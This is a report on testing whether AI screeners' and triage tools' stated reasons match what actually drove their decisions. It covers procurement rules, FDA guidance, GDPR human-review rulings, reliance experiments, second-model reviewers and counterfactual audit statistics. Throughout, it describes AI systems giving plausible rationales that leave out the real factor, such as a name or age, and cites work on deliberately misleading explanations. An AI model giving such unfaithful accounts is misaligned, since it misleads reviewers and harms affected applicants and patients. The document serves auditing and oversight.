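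The rules on testing are more demanding. Before choosing a vendor, agencies must test the products on offer as far as practicable. Contracts must let them regularly monitor the system's performance, risks and effectiveness, perhaps every three or six months. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must choose test data that resembles the data in real use and that the vendor can't access. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for the evaluation. If the agency lets the vendor run the tests instead, the results must, if practicable, be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

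An agency could use these terms to test explanations. It could make altered copies of several hundred CVs that the vendor has never seen, then compare the screener's decisions with the reasons it gives. It could justify the test as risk monitoring, since false reasons can mislead its staff and the applicants. But OMB doesn't list explanations among the things to test, so an agency that measured only how often the screener agreed with its recruiters would also comply with the memo.

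Other buyers may ask for evidence of faithfulness in templates or contracts they don't publish. Of these four, OMB's testing terms and Canada's reviewer checklist come closest to requiring it, but a buyer would have to choose to apply them to explanations. A template's title is also a poor guide to its content. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Explainability Template* has fields for a model's training data, accuracy and fairness tests, and someone could fill in all of those without mentioning why the model reached any particular decision.

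### The FDA's condition for clinical software

A US hospital buying a triage tool also needs to know whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. Finally, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

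FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets these conditions. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one that was three weeks old, and still listed it as final in September. The guidance isn't binding, and vendors can satisfy the law in other ways.

The emergency department tool from the earlier examples would probably meet the first condition, because the FDA doesn't generally treat vital signs taken once at a visit as a signal pattern. But it would probably fail the fourth, because the FDA says clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and are more likely to over-rely on software when rushed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA has moved the limit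 on time-critical decisions from the third condition to the fourth but still hasn't defined "time-critical".

The FDA doesn't actively oversee some software that sorts less urgent cases. In one of the FDA's examples, software assigns patients with chronic low back pain either to conservative treatment or to a surgical specialist. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for this software if it otherwise meets the conditions, but it would enforce them for a similar tool that handled acute back pain after an injury.

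The FDA recommends that vendors meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, its general method, the data its developers used and the results of clinical studies. The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing. Some vendors may need to run usability tests. These recommendations cover whether clinicians get a basis for the advice that they can understand, and the clinical studies show how well the software's advice performs. But the FDA doesn't recommend testing whether the stated basis is the one the software used.

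The condition therefore assumes that the stated basis is the actual one. Suppose the back pain tool recommends conservative treatment because of a patient's age, but its explanation lists a short history of symptoms and no leg weakness. The doctor, like the nurse who rechecked the triage tool's reasons, can confirm both findings and still miss the real reason.

An explanation that misstates how the software reached its recommendation matters less when the software matches patients to a published guideline, because the doctor can look up the guideline and judge the treatment directly. If a short history and no weakness are good medical grounds for conservative treatment, the advice is sound whatever produced it. The explanation matters more where either option is defensible. The tool might recommend conservative treatment for one patient but send a younger patient with the same findings to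 a surgeon, citing the severity of the pain. Each doctor would see a sensible recommendation with accurate facts, and neither would learn that the patients' ages had made the difference.

Some of the FDA's wording could support a stricter reading. The FDA wants vendors to identify the inputs behind the recommendations and make sure those inputs don't omit material information. But a vendor could list age among the tool's inputs in the manual and still show the doctor reasons that leave it out. A hospital has to ask separately whether this happens, even if the tool is a device. The FDA's guidance doesn't cover which requirements apply to devices, so the fact that a tool is a device isn't by itself evidence that anyone has tested its explanations.

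### The end of the federal model card

US hospitals also received information about predictive tools through a federal certification programme for electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the programme, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare schemes. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to give its users 31 pieces of information, together often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these as including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it had learned from, how well it performed and how its developer would maintain it.

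This information described a tool in general. A hospital could find out how often a sepsis alert was right, but not whether the reasons shown with one patient's alert were the ones that had triggered it. Still, it would have helped a hospital plan a test of those reasons, since the hospital could use details of the data and the intended patients to decide which features to alter.

ONC is now removing the model card requirement. In December 2025 it proposed cutting 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness as a reason to drop the model card, according to a law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule of 26 October 2026 cut only 14 criteria, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, calls it a much smaller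 overhaul than the proposal. The rule still eliminates the model card, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, published on 28 October, takes effect on 27 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. Vendors can still supply the information voluntarily, but a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it will have to ask for it when making the purchase, along with anything it wants to know about explanations.

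### Turning a vendor's answer into a testable claim

Suppose Daniel's employer used a questionnaire like the FactSheet, and the vendor replied, "The system gives clear reasons for every score." The vendor has claimed that the system gives reasons and that people can understand them, but not that the reasons match how the system produced the scores. No test of faithfulness could therefore prove the answer wrong.

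The employer could send this follow-up request:

> Which part of the system writes the reasons, and what information does it use? Does it write them before or after the score? Please send results showing whether the reasons match what drove the scores, for the version and settings you are offering us. For each CV feature you changed, please state how many CVs you used, how many times you ran each one, how often the decision changed, and how often the reasons mentioned that feature. If the reasons said a CV lacked something, please state what happened when you added it. Please also include the altered CVs and the full outputs, and give us access so we can repeat the test on CVs you have not seen.

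The vendor now has to make a claim that the employer can check. If it replies that adding a missing qualification to 200 CVs changed the decision in 150 of them, the employer can repeat the test and see whether it gets a similar figure. The request also covers both faults in Daniel's rationale, the irrelevant reason and the unstated factor. The employer can ask what the vendor has done before deciding how to run such a test and what result should count as a pass.

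Asking about a specific version and settings matters because a vendor may otherwise send research on the language model inside its product. That research may not apply to the product, since the hiring experiments showed that a model's treatment of names can depend on the prompt, and an update could change it too. The GovAI Coalition already asks vendors how often they update their models and whether a customer can stay on the current one. A buyer can use the answers to decide when to repeat the test.

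Several of a vendor's likely replies would not show whether its explanations are true to how the decisions were made. A survey in which 94% of recruiters said the reasons were clear only measures whether the reasons are plausible. Saying that the system uses SHAP doesn't show how accurate the attributions are for this product, and a bias audit doesn't examine the reasons. A vendor that has never tested its explanations can say so, and the employer can then ask for access to run its own test.

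A vendor may also refuse because its algorithm is a trade secret. That is a stronger reason to withhold source code than to refuse a counterfactual test, which needs only altered CVs and the system's ordinary output. A licence that bans testing is a more serious obstacle. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to ask their lawyers whether trade secrets and licences would limit their ability to access and test a vendor's system. A small employer may have too little bargaining power to change a standard licence, but it can check for a ban before signing and take any refusal to lift it into account when deciding whether to buy.

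A hospital could send nearly the same request about a triage tool, with patient records in place of CVs. It should ask about the urgency level as well as the reasons, because a small change in a patient's estimated risk may not change the level. It should also use invented or anonymised records if the vendor will see them. For the level 4 patient in the earlier example, the hospital would ask what happened to the level when the vendor changed only the patient's age.

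## What a human reviewer can learn from an explanation

In human review, a person with the power to change an automated decision examines it. The reviewer can catch factual mistakes in an explanation and overturn a decision that looks wrong. But nobody can tell from a single case whether the explanation left out something that drove the decision. The laws on human review don't expressly require the reviewer to check.

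### Human review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If someone is genuinely involved in making a decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. If a company makes a fully automated decision under the contract or consent exception, the person affected can ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

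The GDPR doesn't define genuine involvement, but Europe's data protection authorities have issued guidelines on it. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber cases described below, summarises them. The involvement must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency could have refused to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't have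 explained it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

A score may therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a lender's employee signs off each refusal. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores CVs for employers who almost always follow the scores. The Court didn't say what an employee must know about a score before their review counts.

### The Uber rulings

In a set of rulings on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at what reviewers do. Four drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software searched for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Under the company's protocols, they were to look at facts besides the software's findings.

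The court decided that three of the four deactivations were fully automated anyway. Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023* reports that the review team worked from Krakow and that Uber hadn't shown its review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to the trade publication TaxiPoint, the court also noted that Uber hadn't made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

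The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court found enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview can bring out facts that the software lacked, but it doesn't show the reviewer why the software flagged the driver. With fraud rules, a log can at least record which rule the driver triggered, whereas a language model that screens CVs has no equivalent record of which detail in a CV determined the result.

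The court also ordered Uber to give the other three drivers information about the automated decisions, which Metikoš explains had to include the factors the company took into account and their weights at an aggregated level. But the court limited the right to this information to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and he prefers the broader reading that the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020. On the Amsterdam court's reading, a reviewer's involvement can remove a person's right under the GDPR to demand an explanation, even if the reviewer can't tell whether an explanation is true.

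In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022, after 171 French drivers complained. These cases were simpler because they involved a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL. Uber says its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

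### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal would have turned the restriction on fully automated decisions into a list of cases in which companies may make them. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in March that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had left this change out of its first compromise draft.

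In April the Council's presidency restored a milder version. The draft kept the prohibition and its three exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A new recital, which guides interpretation, would clarify that a company can rely on the exception for automated decisions "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has adopted its own, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Article 22 remains unchanged for now. If the April clarification becomes law, more employers might automate rejections completely and involve a human reviewer only when an applicant complains, but what the reviewer has to know would not change.

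### What other laws expect of a reviewer

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Under California's regulations, a tool substantially replaces human judgment if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. These regulations are more specific than the UK's because they list what the human must do for the involvement to count. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also sets rules on human oversight, but these have been postponed until December 2027 for hiring and triage tools.

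| Rule | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, read with the authorities' guidelines | Enough to be competent to change the decision | Consider the relevant data and change the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Not specified | Have a meaningful part in the decision |
| California regulations | How to interpret and use the tool's output | Analyse the output and other relevant information, and change the decision |
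| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's limits, and people's tendency to rely on it too much | Interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it |

None of these rules expressly requires that the reviewer be able to rerun the system. A recruiter who knows how to use the screener, reads Daniel's whole CV and has the authority to overrule the rejection could probably meet every requirement in the table, but would still have no way to discover that Daniel's name had changed the outcome.

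### Why one case isn't enough

Two hypothetical screeners reject Daniel. Screener A rejects him because he has never led a team, and Screener B rejects him because of his first name. Both write the same rationale, that he lacks team leadership.

| CV | Screener A | Screener B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel, no team leadership | Reject | Reject |
| Daniel, two years leading a team | Interview | Reject |
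| Danielle, no team leadership | Reject | Interview |

A reviewer who handles Daniel's case sees only the first row, where the CV, decision and rationale are the same for both screeners, even though the rationale is faithful only for A. More time or training wouldn't help the reviewer, because the evidence that separates the two screeners is in the other rows. To get that evidence, someone has to run the screener on altered CVs or compare Daniel's case with similar ones.

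*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* defines two requirements for a screener: relevant qualifications must affect its choice, and irrelevant details must not. The researchers test the first with pairs of CVs in which one candidate has qualifications that the other lacks. For the second, they pair equally qualified candidates whose CVs suggest different races or sexes, and check whether the model treats them as equal. Both tests compare two CVs, so a single CV can't show whether a screener meets either requirement.

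A reviewer with access to past files can make rougher comparisons without running the system. In an invented example, the screener has invited 80 people to interview for payroll jobs, and 30 of them, like Daniel, had never led a team. A lack of leadership experience therefore can't be enough on its own to explain Daniel's rejection. But those 30 may have had other strengths that made up for it, so the comparison gives the reviewer a reason to question the rationale without showing that it's false. Many reviewers can't make this comparison because they see only contested rejections.

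A reviewer with only one case can still check the rationale against the file for factual errors, and can notice if the rationale contradicts itself or openly gives an improper reason.

The reviewer can also judge the decision on its merits. A recruiter might think six years of payroll work deserves an interview and overrule the screener without learning why it rejected Daniel. Daniel would get his interview, which probably matters more to him than an accurate account of the software. However, the screener would keep treating other men the same way, and its rationales would still not reveal it.

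### How people respond to advice and explanations

Reviewers can correct the system's mistakes only if they sometimes disagree with it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people disagree with a biased hiring tool. They asked 528 online participants to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with advice from a simulated AI whose racial preferences the researchers controlled. The qualifications on the CVs gave no reason to prefer one race.

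Across 1,526 hiring scenarios, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. In some circumstances the advice influenced even people who considered it poor or unimportant. When participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, they became 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

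The participants made hypothetical choices, and recruiters who have to work with the people they hire might be more careful. The experiment also tested only recommendations, so it doesn't show what adding a rationale would do. Still, an employer can't assume that a reviewer will correct a biased screener just because the reviewer would have chosen fairly without it.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked for diagnoses. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw an explanation that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray.

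The researchers also used models with a deliberate bias, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Clinicians could have seen from the highlighted areas that the model was relying on the wrong place, but few seem to have done so. The explanations therefore did not clearly protect clinicians from biased models, though they helped somewhat when the model was good.

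Other experiments have also produced mixed results. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a case where explanations did help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 731 people across five studies solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested the way out. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the suggested route easy to check. They also relied on the AI less blindly when a correct answer earned them more money.

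The maze result suggests that a rationale is useful when a reviewer can check it. A reviewer can check an explanation of a route by seeing whether the route goes through a wall. Similarly, a reviewer can check "Lacks team leadership" by seeing whether Daniel's CV lists any, but nothing on the page shows whether this caused his rejection.

A completely accurate explanation doesn't guarantee better review. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people, across several experiments, to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. Participants who could see the model's exact weights were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

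### When readers trust the wrong explanation

In *"How Do I Fool You?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed that leaving information out of an explanation can make people trust a model more. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced several explanations of it. Some disclosed race and gender. Others replaced them with correlated features and still predicted most of the model's decisions correctly. The researchers showed the explanations to 47 law students. Although both kinds described the same model, the misleading ones made the students almost ten times as likely to trust it.

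*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measured how plausible people found language models' explanations and, in one sense, how faithful those explanations were. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers generated many related questions like this and checked whether the model's answers matched what a reader would infer from the explanation. The answers did not reliably match, and they matched no more often when people rated the explanation as more plausible.

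A reviewer who finds a rationale convincing therefore has only weak evidence that it is faithful. Hong and Roth's more favourable result suggests that rationales can still be useful to reviewers, but reviewers can't tell which ones to rely on.

### When the reviewer is another model

Some organisations use a second language model to check the first one's work because people can't keep up with the volume. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these model reviewers respond to explanations of how the first model reached its answer. They collected 4,551 judgments from five models on 19 tasks.

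In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is affordable and has good food and service. The reviewing model is given four restaurants, some customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. In one version, the assistant recommends a restaurant that meets all three criteria. In the other, it recommends one that fails exactly one of them, and one of the customer reviews shows the failure, in this case by complaining about an $80 meal for two.

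The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same but varied the account of the assistant's work, which they call a trace. Some recommendations had no trace, while others had a four-step summary or a longer account in which the assistant claimed to have checked each criterion. In the longest trace, the assistant also claimed to have re-examined the criterion that the wrong restaurant failed. The researchers also varied whether each customer review was labeled with the restaurant's name.

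The reviewing models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail in the trace, so an impressive trace did not make them careless about errors. In 98% of the cases they caught, they named the criterion that the restaurant failed. However, three of the models rejected correct recommendations more often as the trace became more elaborate. The table shows how often they did so.

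| Reviewing model | No trace, no labels | Longest trace, no labels | No trace, labels | Longest trace, labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without labels, their rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, though these increases could be due to chance.

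About 60% of the wrong rejections without labels included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a customer review described. Adding the labels eliminated this objection. But the three models still rejected more correct recommendations when the trace was longer, often because no customer review confirmed one of the criteria. Their stated confidence didn't always help identify wrong rejections. Qwen's averaged 94.4% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9% when it correctly accepted one.

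Chen and colleagues work out how a detailed trace could affect the review of 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, averaging over all five models without labels. With no trace, the models miss 7 of the 500 wrong recommendations and reject 195 of the 500 correct ones. With a detailed trace, they miss none of the wrong ones but reject 300 of the correct ones. The trace prevents 7 misses but adds 105 wrongful rejections, so it is worth having only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection.

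A hospital that used a second model to review triage levels could face the same trade-off. If that model rejected many correct levels, nurses would have to recheck them, which is the work it was supposed to save. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how often a reviewing model rejects work known to be correct, as well as its overall accuracy.

The high detection rate is less reassuring about faithfulness because the researchers made sure that the evidence against every wrong recommendation was on the screen. Daniel's CV contains no such evidence, because the rationale in his case matches it. A model reviewing his case would see the same first row of the table as the recruiter and could not tell screener A from screener B any better. The study also used template-written traces and restaurant recommendations, so the exact rates may not apply to hiring.

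### A procedure for reviewing one decision

A recruiter reviewing Daniel's rejection should first read the job description and Daniel's CV, decide whether to interview him, and write down the decision and the reasons before opening the screener's result or rationale. If the recruiter already knows about the rejection because Daniel has complained, they can still put off reading the rationale.

This step has the best experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice on changing a meal, including asking for their own answer first. With 199 participants, these designs as a group reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so reviewers may try to skip the step.

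In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays, and had some of them record a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's findings. Those who did so took no longer over the task. They were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, even when it was right, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first makes a reviewer more independent, which improves the outcome only if the reviewer's own judgment is good enough.

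Next, the recruiter reads the rationale and checks each statement against the CV. The maze studies suggest that people will use an explanation this way if checking is easy, so the screener should link every statement to the relevant line. The restaurant study gives some indirect support for this, since labels that tied evidence to its subject reduced the models' wrong rejections. None of these studies tested recruiters with rationales, but the check is still worth doing because a factual mistake may have caused the rejection.

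The recruiter then asks someone with access to the screener to run it again without the cited reason. Since the reason is something Daniel lacks, that person adds two years of team leadership to a copy of his CV. For the patient at level 4 in the emergency department, the equivalent change would be replacing mild pain with severe pain. The screener should assess the original and the edited copy several times each.

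If the screener still rejects Daniel every time, the employer shouldn't repeat the cited reason to him. But the recruiter can't tell from the rerun what the real reason was. The recruiter could ask for another run with a different first name, but would first have to suspect that the name mattered.

The case for this step is mostly logical, because only a rerun can supply the missing rows of the table. In the experiments on medical questions, deleting a cited reason usually left the model's answer unchanged, which suggests that reviewers would often learn something from a rerun. The experiments don't show that reviewers would make better decisions with the results, since that depends on whether people act on what they learn.

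Finally, the recruiter records the provisional decision, the screener's decision, the final decision and any fault in the rationale. Records like these would have helped Uber if its reviewers had changed decisions. WageIndicator notes that the Amsterdam court couldn't cite any examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver before deciding on a permanent deactivation.

An employer should be careful about judging reviewers by how often they disagree with the screener. A reviewer who never disagrees may be approving everything unread, or may be agreeing with a screener that rarely makes mistakes. The employer can check by adding a few cases with known mistakes to the reviewer's queue and seeing whether the reviewer catches them. The employer should also add some decisions known to be correct, since a reviewer who overturns everything would catch every mistake.

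The records become more useful as they accumulate. One recruiter's disagreement about Daniel could be a matter of taste. But if recruiters have overturned 40 rejections that cited a lack of leadership, and 34 of those applicants were men, the employer has reason to test whether sex affects the screener's decisions. It would first need to know how many men and women the screener had rejected on that ground, because 34 out of 40 would be unremarkable if most of everyone rejected on that ground were men.

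## How to test explanations against decisions

A recruiter who reruns the screener on Daniel's CV learns something about one rejection. To find out how often the screener's rationales are unfaithful, an auditor has to make similar comparisons on hundreds of CVs and allow for occasional random changes in the screener's answers. The counterfactual test is the main method. An auditor can also remove the reasons a rationale cites, keep only those reasons, or check whether the rationale helps anyone predict the screener's next decision.

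### The procedure

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced a counterfactual test for written explanations. The researchers inserted words into a text, looked for insertions that changed a model's decision, and checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted words. An auditor can test a CV screener on the same principle in seven steps.

1. Fix the system and record what it consists of: the dated version of the language model, the prompt, the job description, the setting that controls randomness, and the software that extracts text from CVs. All of these should match what the employer uses. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of names on scores, but their examples suggest that differences may remain for particular combinations of model and job. They advise validating the model and the decision rule together for each job.
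2. Draw a random sample of real applications for that job. Borderline CVs change most easily, so the auditor may want extra ones, but should report them separately because they would inflate the failure rate.
3. List the factors to test before seeing any results. The list should include reasons the rationales often cite, characteristics the law protects, and features of presentation such as layout. Recruiters, past complaints and a language model can all suggest more. One automated search may not be enough. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran theirs five times on one model, it detected an effect of gender every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.
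4. Copy each CV and change one factor in the copy. For names, use many from each group, because a single name can also suggest an age or a social class. Roy and colleagues made 80 versions of each CV, using 40 male and 40 female first names.
5. Run the originals and the copies in random order, each in a new session and each more than once.
6. Compare the decisions, and the scores if the screener gives them.
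7. Where the decision changed, check whether either rationale gives the factor as a reason or both leave it unstated.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that if the decision stayed the same, the result gives no information about whether the rationale is faithful. An auditor therefore can't count unchanged decisions as passes.

That study reports two failure rates, and an auditor should do the same. If 50 of 500 decisions change and 40 of those 50 have rationales that omit the factor, the omission rate is 80% of changed decisions but 8% of all CVs. The first rate measures how often rationales omit the factor when it matters, and the second measures the share of all applicants affected.

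The same steps can test a reason that the rationale does cite. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) sets the standard that a minimal change to whatever an explanation cites as decisive must alter the output in a predictable way. If many rationales cite a lack of team leadership, the auditor adds leadership experience to those CVs and counts how many rejections become interviews. As in the tests on medical questions, an unchanged decision doesn't prove that the reason is false.

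There is some dispute about whether such tests measure faithfulness. Researchers usually don't know what reasoning led to a model's answer, so *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) asks whether the tests measure only self-consistency, meaning agreement between the model's outputs. This matters less to an auditor testing a screener's behaviour than to someone studying how models compute.

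### A name change in 500 CVs

Suppose an auditor takes 500 CVs with male first names and makes copies that differ only in having female ones.

| | Interview with female name | Reject with female name | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview with male name | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Reject with male name | 28 | 272 | 300 |
| Total | 198 | 302 | 500 |

The screener selects 40.0% of the male versions and 39.6% of the female ones, so the impact ratio is 0.99. McNemar's test compares the 30 decisions that turned to rejection with the 28 that turned to interview:

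(30 − 28)² / (30 + 28) = 4 / 58 = 0.07

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. An auditor who stopped here would conclude that names make no difference.

Yet the decision changed for 58 CVs, or 11.6%. McNemar's test detects only a net advantage for one group, and here the changes in the two directions nearly cancel out. That could happen if the screener favored female names on CVs with a lot of administrative work and disfavored them on technical ones. A rationale that leaves out the name is still incomplete for every applicant whose decision depended on it.

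Some of the 58 changes are random. To estimate how many, the auditor reruns the CVs without changing anything. Suppose rerunning the male versions changes 20 decisions (4%), and rerunning the female versions also changes 20. Then about 38 of the 58 changes have another cause, and the name is the only thing the auditor altered. The sampling error is large, so the true excess could plausibly be from about 20 to 55.

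Rerunning both versions matters because a name can make the screener less certain as well as more or less favourable. Suppose a CV gets an interview with probability p under the male name and q under the female name. The chance that two runs disagree is:

- with different names: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- with the male name both times: 2p(1 − p)
- with the female name both times: 2q(1 − q)

Subtracting the average of the two same-name figures from the different-name figure leaves (p − q)², which is zero if the name has no effect on that CV. This difference is at most 1, so an expected excess of 38 means the name affects at least 38 of the CVs. The real number is probably higher, because a CV whose chance of an interview rises from 0.3 to 0.7 adds only 0.16 to the excess.

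Published rates of changed decisions need the same adjustment. In *HALF* (2025), changing only the demographic cues in CVs altered between 9.1% and 37% of decisions, depending on the model. Readers need the rerun rate for the same models and CVs to know how much of that to attribute to demographics. Chen and Xiao point out that a changed decision is a sign of instability rather than error, since the new decision may be the better one. An auditor can still check what the rationale left out without knowing which decision was right.

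### Labelling a single rationale

The 500 pairs show that the screener responds to names, but they don't show which applicants' results changed because of their names. Rerunning the screener with the same names would produce about 20 changes, and the results don't distinguish those from changes caused by names. An auditor who picked one changed pair and called its rationale unfaithful would have a good chance of being wrong.

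Dramatic examples deserve particular suspicion. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared name swaps with plain reruns across four models used for hiring. Of the cases that changed unusually much after a name swap, between 72% and 88% also changed unusually much when rerun under the same name. Most of the dramatic examples therefore involved CVs on which the model's results were unstable even when the name stayed the same.

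To label one case, the auditor runs each version many times. The auditor discards the runs that drew attention to the case, because a case chosen for an extreme result will usually look less extreme the next time. Suppose the screener selects Daniel for an interview in 1 of 20 new runs and Danielle in 18 of 20. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million tries, so the auditor can say that the name drove the rejection. If the figures for another applicant are 9 of 20 and 12 of 20, the auditor can't label that rationale either way.

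Two or three runs of each version are too few. Suppose the auditor runs each version three times and gets three interviews and three rejections in all. Even if the name makes no difference, all three interviews will fall under the same name one time in ten. With five runs of each version, five interviews and five rejections will split perfectly by name one time in 126. Such a split is convincing if the auditor chose the case in advance, but it could easily occur by chance somewhere among 58 changed pairs, so ten or more runs of each version would be safer.

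Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used 30 responses per prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. They suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30. For their evaluation, they counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less, and they left out edits in between. An auditor labelling individual rationales could similarly use an "unclear" category.

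Turning the randomness setting down to zero doesn't avoid the problem, because the auditor would then be testing different settings from the employer's, and the decision on a borderline CV might still change after any trivial edit. A placebo edit, such as changing "Daniel" to "David", can help the auditor detect this. If it alters as many decisions as changing "Daniel" to "Danielle", the screener is reacting to small changes in the text, and the auditor has no evidence that it is reacting to sex.

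### How many cases to test

An auditor who tests a random sample of 59 cases and finds no failures can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of finding no failures in 59 cases would be 0.95^59, or about 0.048. Supporting a rate below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 cases with no failures.

| To support a failure rate below | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
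| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor must choose a row and column of the table before starting. Someone who plans for 59 cases, finds a failure in the last one and then carries on to 93 has had two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

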